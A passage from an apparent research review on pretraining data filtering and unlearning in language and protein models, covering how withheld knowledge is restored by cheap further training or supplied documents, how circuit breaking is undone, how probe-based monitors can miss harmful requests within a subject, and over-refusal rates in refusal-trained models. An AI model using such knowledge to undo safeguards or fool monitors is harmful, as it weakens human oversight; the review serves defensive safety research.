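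The filtered models seem to truly lack most of the knowledge the test covers. But even the unfiltered model had learned little of it, scoring only 36.3% on the cloze test, while some other open models of similar size, trained on far more text, scored between 46% and 50%. Those models may have learned the same facts from a wider range of documents, including ones that a filter would miss. The experiment can't show whether the same filter would keep a stronger model's score at chance.

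### Teaching the knowledge back

Anyone with an open-weight model can train it further on the material that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues did this with about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, roughly one token for every 1,800 in pretraining. The trial was demanding because the papers came from the same collection that the test's writers had drawn on. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. An unfiltered model treated with circuit breaking, the unlearning technique that scrambles activations on harmful text, returned to its original score after a small amount of training.

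The contrast was even clearer when the models were trained on harmless text. Training on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, presumably because the knowledge was still in the weights and any disturbance could bring it out, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own use is therefore unlikely to give it that knowledge by accident.

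In a University of Oxford announcement of the study, co-author Stephen Casper said the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. This overstates the results, since scores did rise with training. In their own summary, O'Brien and colleagues more carefully describe the models as resistant to tampering but not immune to it. They don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, but they hope it will stop people who can't get such data.

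The protection from filtering therefore depends mostly on how scarce the data is. According to the paper, anyone who can briefly train the model further can usually train it for longer at little extra cost. Collecting suitable documents is harder. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble than a harmless proxy.

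### Supplying the knowledge in a document

Further training isn't necessary if a user can give the model a document containing the missing information. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial with the abstract at hand. The researchers then asked the questions with and without the abstract.

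The filtered models did little better than chance without the document, but nearly matched the unfiltered model when they had it. The researchers suggest that the best answers may draw on both the document and what a model already knows, which would explain the small remaining gap.

This result rules out the most extreme worry about monitoring, that a filtered model's activations contain nothing useful about a dangerous passage, because a model can't answer questions about a passage without representing some of its content. But the questions were meant to be trivial with the abstract in view, so the model may often have answered them by matching phrases between the abstract and the options. A model could do that and still treat the passage as generic technical prose, so the worry about probes remains.

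Filtering limits what a model knows. Circuit breaking complements it by disrupting how the model processes a subject, wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed the questions even when the abstract contained the answer. However, none of the defences, alone or combined, held up when the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the document.

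The success of that combination is indirect evidence about monitoring. Circuit breaking has to disrupt the model on one kind of text but not on others, so the finished model must process them differently, and filtering evidently didn't prevent this. A probe might not work as well, because it can only use distinctions the model already represents, while circuit breaking changes the model and may create the distinction it needs.

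A model's ability to use documents can even be an advantage for a company that runs the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. Legitimate researchers could then get the model's help, while the model itself would still lack the knowledge.

### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect in the same month. They compared pairs of models trained on the same number of documents, with and without text about weapons of mass destruction. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. Chance is 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or about a third. Scores on general knowledge, code, prose and ordinary science didn't fall significantly, and results for mathematics were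 noisy.

Much of the difference between a loss of one third and a fall to chance comes from the tests. On the full version of WMDP-Bio, O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed 42% to 46% of the advantage over chance, close to Anthropic's one third. Only the cloze test showed a complete loss. Chen and colleagues don't report results for a version of their test without the shortcuts, so their filter may have removed more real knowledge than the reported figure implies. The comparison is rough because the models, filters and questions all differed.

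The experiment also showed how hard it is to judge a filter before using it. Chen and colleagues first tested six kinds of classifier on documents written by a language model. A large model following written instructions did best, but running it on the whole dataset would have taken too much computation, so they used a much smaller classifier and tried the large model as a second check. With that check, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than the unfiltered one. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

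They left open whether further training or a well-chosen prompt would bring the knowledge back. Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities.

### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Some of the most useful AI models in biology are trained on biological sequences instead of text. A protein language model trains on the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins and learns to fill in hidden parts, much as a language model predicts words. Other models do something similar with DNA. Developers typically release these models with open weights, and few have any safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards on 95% of frontier language models but on only 1.4% of notable biological models of other kinds.

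Two well-known exceptions rely on filtering. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for its open version. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly. It therefore matters a great deal whether the effects of filtering last.

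Early evidence on filtering was discouraging. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that further training could quickly restore some of the knowledge missing from Evo 2, and that linear probes could read relevant signals from its activations without further training. The signals were modest but comparable to what a different model achieved without such a filter.

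The probe worked on a filtered model, but it read out information that the filter was supposed to keep from the model, so anyone with the weights could use that information too. The probe also predicted properties of viruses, which is different from detecting when someone is working on one. Because Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered version of Evo 2, they couldn't measure what the filter had changed.

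Researchers at the AI Security Institute solved that last problem by training their own models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used an established design called ESM-2 at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained an unfiltered model at each size and compared it with models whose training data had been filtered more or less broadly. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

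Removing viral proteins from the training data made models of every size worse at filling in hidden parts of viral sequences, but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect also grew with scale. As the models went from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between their predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins and laboratory results rose by 0.196 without filtering, but only by 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

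At the sizes tested, larger filtered models didn't work out the missing material from what remained. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened because the unfiltered ones kept learning more about viruses and the filtered ones mostly didn't. This is encouraging for filtering, since larger models might have been expected to infer more of what was removed.

These averages hide a lot of variation between virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for more than three quarters of the lost ability to fill in sequences, and for some other families the model lost little ability to predict mutations. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between model sizes may also be due to chance. ESM-2 is relatively weak on viral proteins even without filtering, which limits how much ability a filter can remove.

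At 650 million parameters, most of the benefit of filtering came from removing about 0.1% of the data. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but its effect on viral proteins was only about 1.6 times as large.

The researchers also trained linear probes to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds, from internal values that measure how strongly the model connects each pair of positions. For viral proteins, filtering lowered the probes' precision by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters, 1.7 at 650 million and 2.8 at 3 billion. For other proteins, precision rose slightly in the two largest models.

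This is one of the few direct measurements of how filtering affects probe performance. The loss is small, though it grows with scale. But folding follows the same physical rules in viral and non-viral proteins, so a model can learn most of the information this probe uses from the proteins that remain. A probe for something specific to viruses might lose much more. The study also doesn't include a probe that distinguishes viral proteins from others, which would be closer to a monitor's task.

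### Why one filter seems to last and the other doesn't

Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. The AI Security Institute concluded that filtering was effective and selective but not necessarily durable. This seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, a study that some of the Institute's staff helped write.

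The results conflict partly because the researchers asked different questions. O'Brien and colleagues applied a fixed amount of further training and checked whether the filtered models were still behind. Maiwald and colleagues kept training until the filtered models had caught up, then reported how much training that took. The amounts of computation were not very different. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the further training in *Deep Ignorance* took about 13 billion billion operations. The largest protein model needed between 14 and 24 billion billion to recover fully.

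Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already has the right data. O'Brien and colleagues report that their models hadn't fully caught up after that much training, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. Either way, computing costs wouldn't stop a determined group. *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtering lasts far longer than circuit breaking, and the protein study doesn't dispute that.

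A more important difference is that protein data is easier to find than the relevant text. Most of the relevant protein sequences are already public, in standard databases and a standard format. Documents that explain a dangerous procedure are scattered, and it takes an expert to recognise the good ones. Neither cost estimate includes the work of finding data, which adds little for proteins but could be the largest cost for text.

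The tests may also have made recovery look easier for protein models. Maiwald and colleagues trained their models to fill in missing parts of sequences, and one of their main tests measured that same skill. The language models trained on scientific papers but had to answer exam questions, which meant using what they had read in a different form. They may have become good at predicting the papers long before their exam scores rose.

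The knowledge itself probably differs as well. Many proteins follow shared patterns, so each example teaches a model something about others like it. Facts in text are more independent, so learning the answer to one exam question often doesn't help with the next. Neither study tested this explanation, but it is plausible and fits another of the protein results. Further training on laboratory data about non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed, restored part of the filtered protein models' lost ability to predict mutations in viral proteins. Wikipedia articles had no such effect on the filtered language models, although the articles were also much less closely related to the missing material.

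Model size could matter too. Among the protein models, larger ones took more compute to recover the withheld knowledge, and the researchers think this might become an obstacle for much larger models. The larger protein models improved faster with each step of further training, but they also had more to recover. The language models in *Deep Ignorance* were more than twice the size of the largest protein model, so their size may explain some of their resistance.

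### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues also had to explain why filtering worked on biology when both Li and colleagues and Maini and colleagues had found that removing toxic or harmful text could make models less safe after further treatment. They suggested that filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently. A model that never sees the few documents containing a fact has no other way to learn it, but it can pick up a propensity from almost any text.

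O'Brien and colleagues tested the second half of this idea by attacking the models from *Safety Pretraining*. They compared one filtered model with one unfiltered model on 250 harmful requests. Filtering did little to protect against further training, and prompts that contained examples of harmful answers worked considerably better on the filtered model than on the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking helped protect both models, so some defenses do work on models this small, and the failure was specific to filtering.

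The protein study offers some support for the first half. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, performance fell mainly on those families and stayed about the same on the rest. Knowledge of one family evidently depended on data from that family, as the hypothesis predicts. But the study also shows that a model can quickly learn precise knowledge once someone supplies the right examples, even if it had no way to learn it from its remaining data.

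Several differences between the experiments could also account for some of the contrast behind the hypothesis. The biology models were four times larger than the models from *Safety Pretraining* and hadn't been through instruction training. The filters removed different amounts of text, the attacks differed, and one set of results came from an exam while the other came from a language model grading written answers. A convincing test would filter out a body of knowledge and a tendency from the same dataset, then apply the same attacks to models of the same size.

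Many real dangers also involve both knowledge and tendencies. Deceiving people, for example, takes a tendency to deceive and some knowledge of how people can be fooled, so it isn't obvious which half of the hypothesis should apply to a model that deceives.

The hypothesis also concerns only what models do, and O'Brien and colleagues say little about what happens inside them. They leave for future work the question of what ignorance looks like in a model's internal mechanisms, and they released their models partly so that others could study it. Because the filtered and unfiltered versions differ only in their data, researchers could train the same probe on each and compare how well it recognises dangerous biology at a fixed rate of false alarms. *Deep Ignorance* shows that a filtered model can make good use of a dangerous document, but it does not include this comparison, so it does not show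 whether a probe would detect that use.

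## Medical knowledge: a direct test of probes on filtered models

In January 2026, Rathi and Radford published the probe comparison that *Deep Ignorance* lacks, using medical knowledge in place of dangerous biology. They also trained filtered models to refuse medical questions, which tests whether a developer can still control a model's behaviour on a subject that barely appeared in its training data.

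### Medicine as a stand-in

Researchers can measure how a filter affects an ability only if the unfiltered model has that ability. Small models have few dangerous abilities, and Rathi and Radford couldn't afford to train large ones. They studied medical knowledge instead, because small models can learn some medicine and public exams can test it. In early trials, models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text, so the researchers switched to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

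Rathi and Radford wanted to remove medicine but keep the closely related field of biology, much as a developer might want to remove weapons-related biology and keep the rest. They counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology and neurology as medical, but not psychiatry, public health or non-medical genetics. This division is somewhat arbitrary, since it mostly follows the topics in the exams they used.

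### Dropping pages, masking words and removing words

A document filter keeps or drops whole pages, so it works poorly for medical text, much of which is scattered. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so dropping them also discards a lot of non-medical text. The filter still leaves medical text behind, because about 77% of all pages contained at least one medical token.

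Their token filter uses a small classifier to label each token in context, so "virus" can count as medical on one page but not on a page about computer security. The researchers tried two ways of handling the medical tokens. Suppose the classifier marks only "warfarin", a blood thinner, in the sentence "She took warfarin before the flight". With loss masking, the word stays in the model's input and can help it predict what follows, but the model isn't trained to predict the word itself. With removal, a placeholder replaces the word in the input.

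Loss masking keeps the sentence intact but lets the model form some internal representation of medical words, because they help it predict the words around them. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text. Tests on models with 521 million parameters used filters that took out between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same damage to medicine, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering did.

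### How much medicine the models lost

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect of each filter as a compute slowdown. This is how many times more computation a filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, they estimated a slowdown of about 7,000 times with token removal and about 30 times with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

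Computation in these experiments grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so these ratios can be converted into model sizes. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered one about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million. The figure of 7,000 is probably rough, because a 22-million-parameter model is smaller than any in the main comparison.

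Predicting text is also a slightly unfair test, because loss masking directly stops a model from being trained to predict medical words. The researchers therefore gave their largest models multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. The filtered models scored around chance on both. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores, and neither kind of filter noticeably lowered scores in other subjects.

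On common health questions that required a written answer, models trained with token filtering were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Their mistakes suggest they could use medical words in a sentence without connecting them to medicine. The model trained with loss masking blamed botulism on bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, filtered models talked about low temperatures.

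Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, reused this set-up with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. Their own method trains a model against medical text during pretraining, and they included token removal for comparison. At the largest size, token removal raised the loss on medical exam answers by 3.04, compared with 1.27 for document filtering, which supports the finding that token removal removes more medical knowledge. It also raised the loss on biology answers more, by 1.01 compared with 0.44. Both filters raised the loss on medicine about three times as much as the loss on biology, so in this replication token removal looks stronger but no more precise. However, Glarou and Jaggi compared only one setting of each filter at that size, whereas Rathi and Radford compared ranges of settings, so the earlier claim of better precision may still be right.

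The replication also found that token removal had a smaller advantage over document filtering than Rathi and Radford reported when someone trains the knowledge back in. The model trained with token removal needed 230,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model did, about twice as many as the document-filtered model. In Rathi and Radford's experiments with 1.8-billion-parameter models, the ratio was almost nine. They also found both kinds of filtering harder to undo than RMU, an unlearning method. Even the 230,000 tokens needed in the replication are a tiny fraction of the roughly 20 billion used in pretraining. However, a model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style, so restoring its ability to answer medical questions may take more training.

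### Why larger models lose more and relearn faster

As models grew, Rathi and Radford's filters had a bigger effect on medical ability, but undoing that effect took a smaller share of the pretraining computation. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) offers an explanation for both trends. In their main experiments, Marosi and Antal let models read chess games but withheld some or all of the training signal for replies to check, which closely resembles loss masking. They then compared models that were equally good at predicting the rest of the game.

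Let *f* be the fraction of the training signal that remains. In a given position, the model's odds of choosing a legal reply over one that leaves the king in danger are approximately:

odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0)

Suppose a fully trained model has odds of 9 to 1 (90%), and a model without any of this training has odds of 1 to 1 (50%). A model that keeps 10% of the signal then has odds of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, or about 64%. The 0.9 × 1 term is what the model learns from everything outside the filter.

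As the models improved, the odds for a model with none of the signal fell from about 13% of the fully trained model's odds to about 1.4%. The gap widened because the rest of the data supplied a shrinking share of what a good player could do. The same general progress also reduced the training needed to add the missing skill. Once the researchers restored the signal, their most advanced chess models needed less than 8% of the training a new model would have needed, even counting a warm-up period. In a test closer to document filtering, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with only 3% of the usual text about Rust, a programming language. It later closed half of the gap in predicting Rust terms with about 2% of the tokens the unfiltered model needed to reach the same accuracy.

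The equation also suggests that leaks matter more in better models. If 10% of the signal gets through and the odds without it are only 1.4% of the full odds, almost 90% of the remaining ability comes from the leak. This may help explain why filtering became much less effective when Rathi and Radford deliberately added labelling errors. Even their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. The equation worked without adjustment for chess and for a larger model's knowledge of country capitals, but several other skills needed a fitted correction. Marosi and Antal didn't test it on medicine.

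### What the probes could read

To test monitoring, Rathi and Radford ran each pretrained model on about two million tokens labelled as medical or non-medical. They trained linear probes at different layers to tell the two apart. The probes therefore had plenty of labelled examples, even though medical text was scarce in pretraining.

The probes on filtered models were only marginally worse than those on unfiltered ones. Small models trained with token filtering showed a clear gap, but it closed as the models grew. If filtering had badly entangled medicine with other concepts, linear probes should have performed worse than they did. This is good evidence that filtered models retain information a monitor can use, at least for recognising a broad subject.

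The test is fairly easy, though, because many medical tokens are recognisable from the word alone. Running the same probe on a network with random weights would show how much of the score comes from vocabulary, a control that Marosi and Antal use for their own probes. Rathi and Radford also report overall classification performance, not detection at a strict false-alarm rate. However, a real monitor would judge a whole message, and small errors on individual tokens may largely cancel out over a few hundred tokens.

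In a second test, the researchers trained probes to make a finer distinction, between text on neurology and text on infectious disease. The text came from medRxiv, a site for medical papers that have not yet been peer-reviewed, and the filters had targeted both subjects. Probes on models trained with token filtering did substantially worse than probes on unfiltered models, while probes on document-filtered models did about as well. All the models were about equally good at distinguishing either subject from non-medical text, so the weakness was specific to distinctions within medicine.

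This is the most direct evidence so far that filtering can make a model harder to monitor, but it comes only from models with 61 million parameters. Token filtering also weakened the main medical probe at that size, but that gap closed in larger models, so the finer gap might close too.

The chess experiments give some reason for hope. Marosi and Antal trained models on games in which no check ever occurs, then tested them on pairs of positions with a king in check. Both positions had the same two candidate moves, but the move that was legal in the first was illegal in the second. A model that ignored the board would never get both right. The smallest model, with about 10 million parameters, preferred the legal move in both positions 65% of the time, and a model with 163 million parameters did so 78% of the time. Fully trained models did so 93% to 97% of the time.

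Models can therefore make some fine distinctions within a subject they never practised, and larger models do this better. But a reply to check follows from the ordinary rules for moving pieces, which the chess models had learned from the rest of the game, while much of what separates neurology from infectious disease doesn't follow from anything outside medicine. The chess evidence also comes from the models' choice of moves, and a probe might detect more or less than those moves showed.

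### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer may want a model to refuse questions about the withheld subject, because it might otherwise give a confident wrong answer, such as the one about botulism. Rathi and Radford further trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse consumer health questions in one sentence and to reply normally to ordinary instructions. The instructions came from a collection called Alpaca, with the medical ones removed. The researchers repeated this training with three random seeds and tested the models on new prompts of both kinds.

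The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary instructions notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model generalised poorly, refusing ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions.

That last failure may be partly due to the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to produce a single special token instead of a written refusal, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary instructions and lagged only slightly behind the unfiltered one on health questions. Token removal still did best, so its advantage looks more solid than the disadvantage of document filtering.

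The probe results would have predicted a different ranking of the filtering methods by refusals. Document filtering preserved the model's ability to tell neurology from infectious disease but gave the worst refusals, while token removal gave the best. A developer who wants to know how a filtered model will behave therefore has to test its behaviour as well as its activations. Rathi and Radford don't report a separate refusal rate for biology, the subject closest to the filtered medical material. A model might refuse health questions and answer most ordinary ones, but still wrongly refuse a student asking how cells divide.

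### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model separates tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. On this account, a medical question stands out because it is unfamiliar, even if the model doesn't understand the subject. This is enough for a model that should refuse all medical questions. It helps much less in telling neurology from infectious disease, because both are unfamiliar.

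The account would also make these results compatible with the finding by Li and colleagues that exposure to toxic text makes toxicity easier to detect and steer. Clean pages contain almost every word in a typical insult, just not in that combination, so unfamiliar words are little help in detecting toxicity and the model needs some concept of it. Medical text has its own vocabulary, so a probe could use unfamiliar words to detect it even if the model lacks medical concepts.

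The refusal results partly fit this explanation. Removal makes medical words more unfamiliar to the model than loss masking does, and it led to more refusals. Document filtering leaves many medical words on the remaining pages, so medicine may be too familiar to stand out, while the training data may still contain too little of it for the model to recognise it as a subject.

One difficulty with this account is that many health questions use everyday words. The test set includes questions about dry lips and red eyes, and even a heavily filtered model has read those words. If the model refuses such questions too, it must be responding to unfamiliar combinations of words, or to the general form of a health question. Rathi and Radford offer their account tentatively. Researchers could test it by asking the model about obscure subjects unrelated to medicine. If unfamiliarity is the trigger, the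 model should refuse many of those questions too.

It also matters whether a model's representation of unfamiliarity is closely related to its representation of danger. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two in ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had one prompt about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, one asking for something harmful or private, and a harmless partner for each that the model could answer.

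The two kinds of refusal involved similar shifts in the models' activations. The shift from answerable to unanswerable prompts and the shift from harmless to harmful ones had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. A probe trained on harmful prompts was 80% to 86% accurate at recognising unanswerable ones, but a probe trained on unanswerable prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate at recognising harmful ones, where guessing would give 50%. If a filtered model refuses because a topic is unfamiliar, a monitor built on that signal may be poor at recognising harm. This evidence is indirect, because none of the models was trained on filtered data.

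### When the model knows the dangerous answers

Experiments on models that keep their dangerous knowledge appear to contradict Rathi and Radford. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) took finished models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained them further on biology text in which a special marker preceded the hazardous sentences. Each model was then trained to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse them when it wasn't. Users would never have access to the marker.

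After refusal training alone, a 14-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. After also learning the marked answers, it wrongly refused 33. The researchers also varied how many of the marked answers were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more of the hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs. The correlation is moderate, and training on wrong answers might make a model less selective for reasons other than lost knowledge. Still, because the researchers deliberately changed the answers and held the other training data fixed, this is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated models.

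The two studies tested different distinctions. Rathi and Radford's models had to separate health questions from general instructions, which they could do without knowing any medicine. Lee and colleagues' task was to separate hazardous biology from ordinary virology, which share most of their vocabulary, and knowledge seems to help with that. Removing knowledge may therefore make it easier for a model to refuse a whole subject but harder for it to refuse only the hazardous part.

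A developer could use this to guess where a filtered model will be hard to monitor. If unfamiliarity is the main signal, the model should be good at telling withheld text from kept text, but poor at telling two kinds of withheld text apart. The broad keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed both dangerous biology and much of the harmless text related to it. A more precise filter would bring the boundary between withheld and kept text closer to the boundary between dangerous and harmless text, which is the one a monitor has to detect. But the withheld and kept text would then share more words, which would weaken the signal from unfamiliarity.

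### A monitor that recognises only the subject

To see how losing fine distinctions could weaken a monitor, suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages, including 20,000 about biology, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor distinguishes biology from other topics perfectly, but its scores among biology messages are unrelated to harm.

The monitor can flag all 20,000 biology messages and catch every harmful one, but only one flagged message in 200 will be harmful. If staff can review only 1,000 messages, raising the threshold doesn't help, because the 1,000 highest-scoring messages would contain about five harmful ones, the same as a random sample of 1,000 biology messages.

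Now suppose another monitor can also rank messages within biology, catching 60% of the harmful ones while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would see 259 alarms from the biology messages, 60 of them real. Compared with the previous monitor, they would review a quarter as many alarms and find twelve times as many harmful messages.

The usual headline score, AUROC across all traffic, would not show the first monitor's weakness. The monitor ranks a harmful message above every message outside biology but does no better than chance against harmless biology messages. Because those make up only 2% of the traffic, its AUROC is still about 0.99. A developer could get this excellent score on a filtered model and still have a monitor that can't pick out the dangerous biology questions. Testing the monitor on biology messages alone would reveal the problem, giving an AUROC of 0.5.

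Such a monitor could still be a useful first stage. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent research, Anthropic has a system in which a probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second check that takes more computation. In this example, sending on every biology message would mean rechecking only 2% of the traffic. The second check could use a separate, unfiltered model that users can't talk to, so the model that answers the request wouldn't need the knowledge to judge it. The developer would still lose some accuracy, because a probe that recognises only the subject would add little to the second check. Anthropic's second stage combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's because the two tend to make somewhat different mistakes, according to the same review.

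A monitor that cannot rank requests within a subject at all is an extreme case. Rathi and Radford found that the finer probes got worse but did not fail completely, and their probes separated two branches of medicine, not harmful requests from harmless ones.

### From medicine to dangerous knowledge

Medicine is probably a favourable case for filtering. *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that medical text is considerably easier to classify than dual-use knowledge about weapons. This helps the filter and probably also the probe, since both depend on the text standing out. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes a method for confining such knowledge to removable parts of a model, warns that some dual-use abilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

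The models were also small. Rathi and Radford say much more capable models might learn a withheld subject from the few examples a filter misses, or from documents that a user or search tool supplies. They think filtering would help monitors even then, because a model without the knowledge would have to work through a problem at length in writing, which would give a monitor more to read. They didn't test this, and it applies only if the model actually writes out its reasoning.

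Their chat training was also simple. The models learned to refuse by imitating example answers, without any training on which of two answers is better. In Li and colleagues' work on toxicity, the effect of the pretraining data depended heavily on the kind of post-training that followed. Commercial models go through far more post-training than either study used, so the advantage of token removal might grow or disappear in them.

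None of the experiments on filtered medical models tested whether probes could detect harmful intent. The health questions all looked innocent, and the correct response to each was the same refusal. Some clues to a harmful purpose, such as an interest in avoiding notice or in hurting a particular group, appear in ordinary language, and a filter aimed at technical knowledge would leave most of that language in the training data. Filtering might therefore barely reduce a monitor's ability to detect intent, but testing that would take pairs of requests that share a subject and differ only in purpose.

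## Unlearning: what stays inside a model that seems to have forgotten

A developer who discovers dangerous knowledge in a large trained model can rarely afford to filter the data and retrain from scratch. Unlearning costs much less because it takes only a little more training.

Unlearning might also leave a model easier to monitor than withholding the knowledge from pretraining would. An unlearned model was trained on plenty of text about the unwanted subject, so it may still represent the subject clearly enough for a probe to detect. But the dangerous knowledge may also remain, even if the model's answers don't reveal it. Researchers have therefore started to examine what is left inside these models.

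### How the main methods work

Most unlearning methods need two collections of text, a forget set that covers what the model should lose and a retain set that covers what it should keep.

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. Pretraining lowers the model's loss, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. This quickly damages other abilities, so developers usually add ordinary training on the retain set. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, write the combined objective, known as gradient difference, as:

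minimise −*L*(forget) + *L*(retain)

The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it by making an unwanted answer even less likely, long after the model has stopped giving that answer. This can eventually ruin the model's language. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *RA²* that gradient ascent cut one 7-billion-parameter model's general knowledge score from 58.1% to 27.0%, where guessing gives 25%. When asked which pigment makes plants green, a model trained this way produced little more than punctuation.

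*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a more stable method, NPO. It works like DPO but uses only the worse answer in each pair. Let *r* be the probability the model now gives to an unwanted answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. The NPO loss, which *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) writes out in full, then simplifies to:

(2/*β*) log(1 + *r*^*β*)

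Here *β* is a setting the developer chooses. The loss can't go below zero, so it falls less and less as the answer becomes less likely. With *β* = 1, the push to make the answer less likely starts as strong as in gradient ascent. It falls to about 18% of that strength once the answer is ten times less likely than before, and 2% once it is a hundred times less likely.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the model's activations instead of targeting its answers directly. The developer picks a layer and a random vector. Training pushes the activations at that layer towards the random vector on text from the forget set, and keeps them close to their original values on text from the retain set. Later layers then receive activations they can't use whenever the forbidden subject comes up. Circuit breaking is similar but has no random target.

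### Comparing with a model that never learned

The right baseline for an unlearned model's score on the forget set is the score of a retain-only model, not zero. A retain-only model never saw the material, but it would still get some questions right by guessing or by reasoning from related knowledge. An unlearned model that scores higher than the retain-only model has probably kept some of the knowledge, and one that scores much lower has probably lost things it should have kept.

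Even a model whose answers perfectly match the retain-only model's may still hold knowledge it was meant to forget. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically in both languages, so the bilingual model seemed to have lost its Korean. With further training, however, it regained the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. When the researchers trained a new, randomly initialised model to copy the same outputs, it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from something left in its weights.

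Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, looked for traces of forgotten knowledge in image classifiers. A classifier turns a picture into a list of features, and its last layer matches those features to a class such as "airplane". The researchers made the classifiers forget whole classes, then used labelled pictures from every class to train a linear probe on the features.

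One unlearning method trains the network on random labels for the pictures it is meant to forget. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it reduced accuracy on a forgotten class from 94% to zero, but a probe still recognised the class 92% of the time. Changing only the last layer also reduced accuracy on the class to zero, although it left the network's features unchanged.

Only 15 points of the 92% probe accuracy are a sign of incomplete forgetting, because a probe on a retain-only network, which had never seen the class, reached 77%. Features learned from other pictures are evidently good enough to recognise most pictures of the unseen class.

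The retain-only results also help in judging filtering, because a perfect filter would produce a retain-only model. They suggest that a probe can work quite well on a subject that was absent from the model's training data, but usually less well than on one that was included. The loss was larger when the researchers withheld more classes. With three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes missing, probe accuracy on those classes fell from 94% to 67%. With 20 classes missing from Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, it fell from 66% to 30%. The one exception was a single class of CIFAR-100, a set with 100 classes, where the probe did better on the retain-only network, at 85% against 75%, though that class has only 100 test pictures.

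These probes had to identify the exact class, which is harder than flagging a broad subject. Rathi and Radford's finer-grained medical probes similarly performed worse under token filtering. But image classifiers are very different from language models, so the size of the loss may not be the same in language models.

Gao and colleagues also propose a way to remove more information from the features, and several versions brought probe accuracy below the retain-only level. They count this as an improvement, which makes sense if the aim is to erase a class. A developer who wants to detect the subject later would prefer probe accuracy to stay high.

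### An audit of 398 unlearned models

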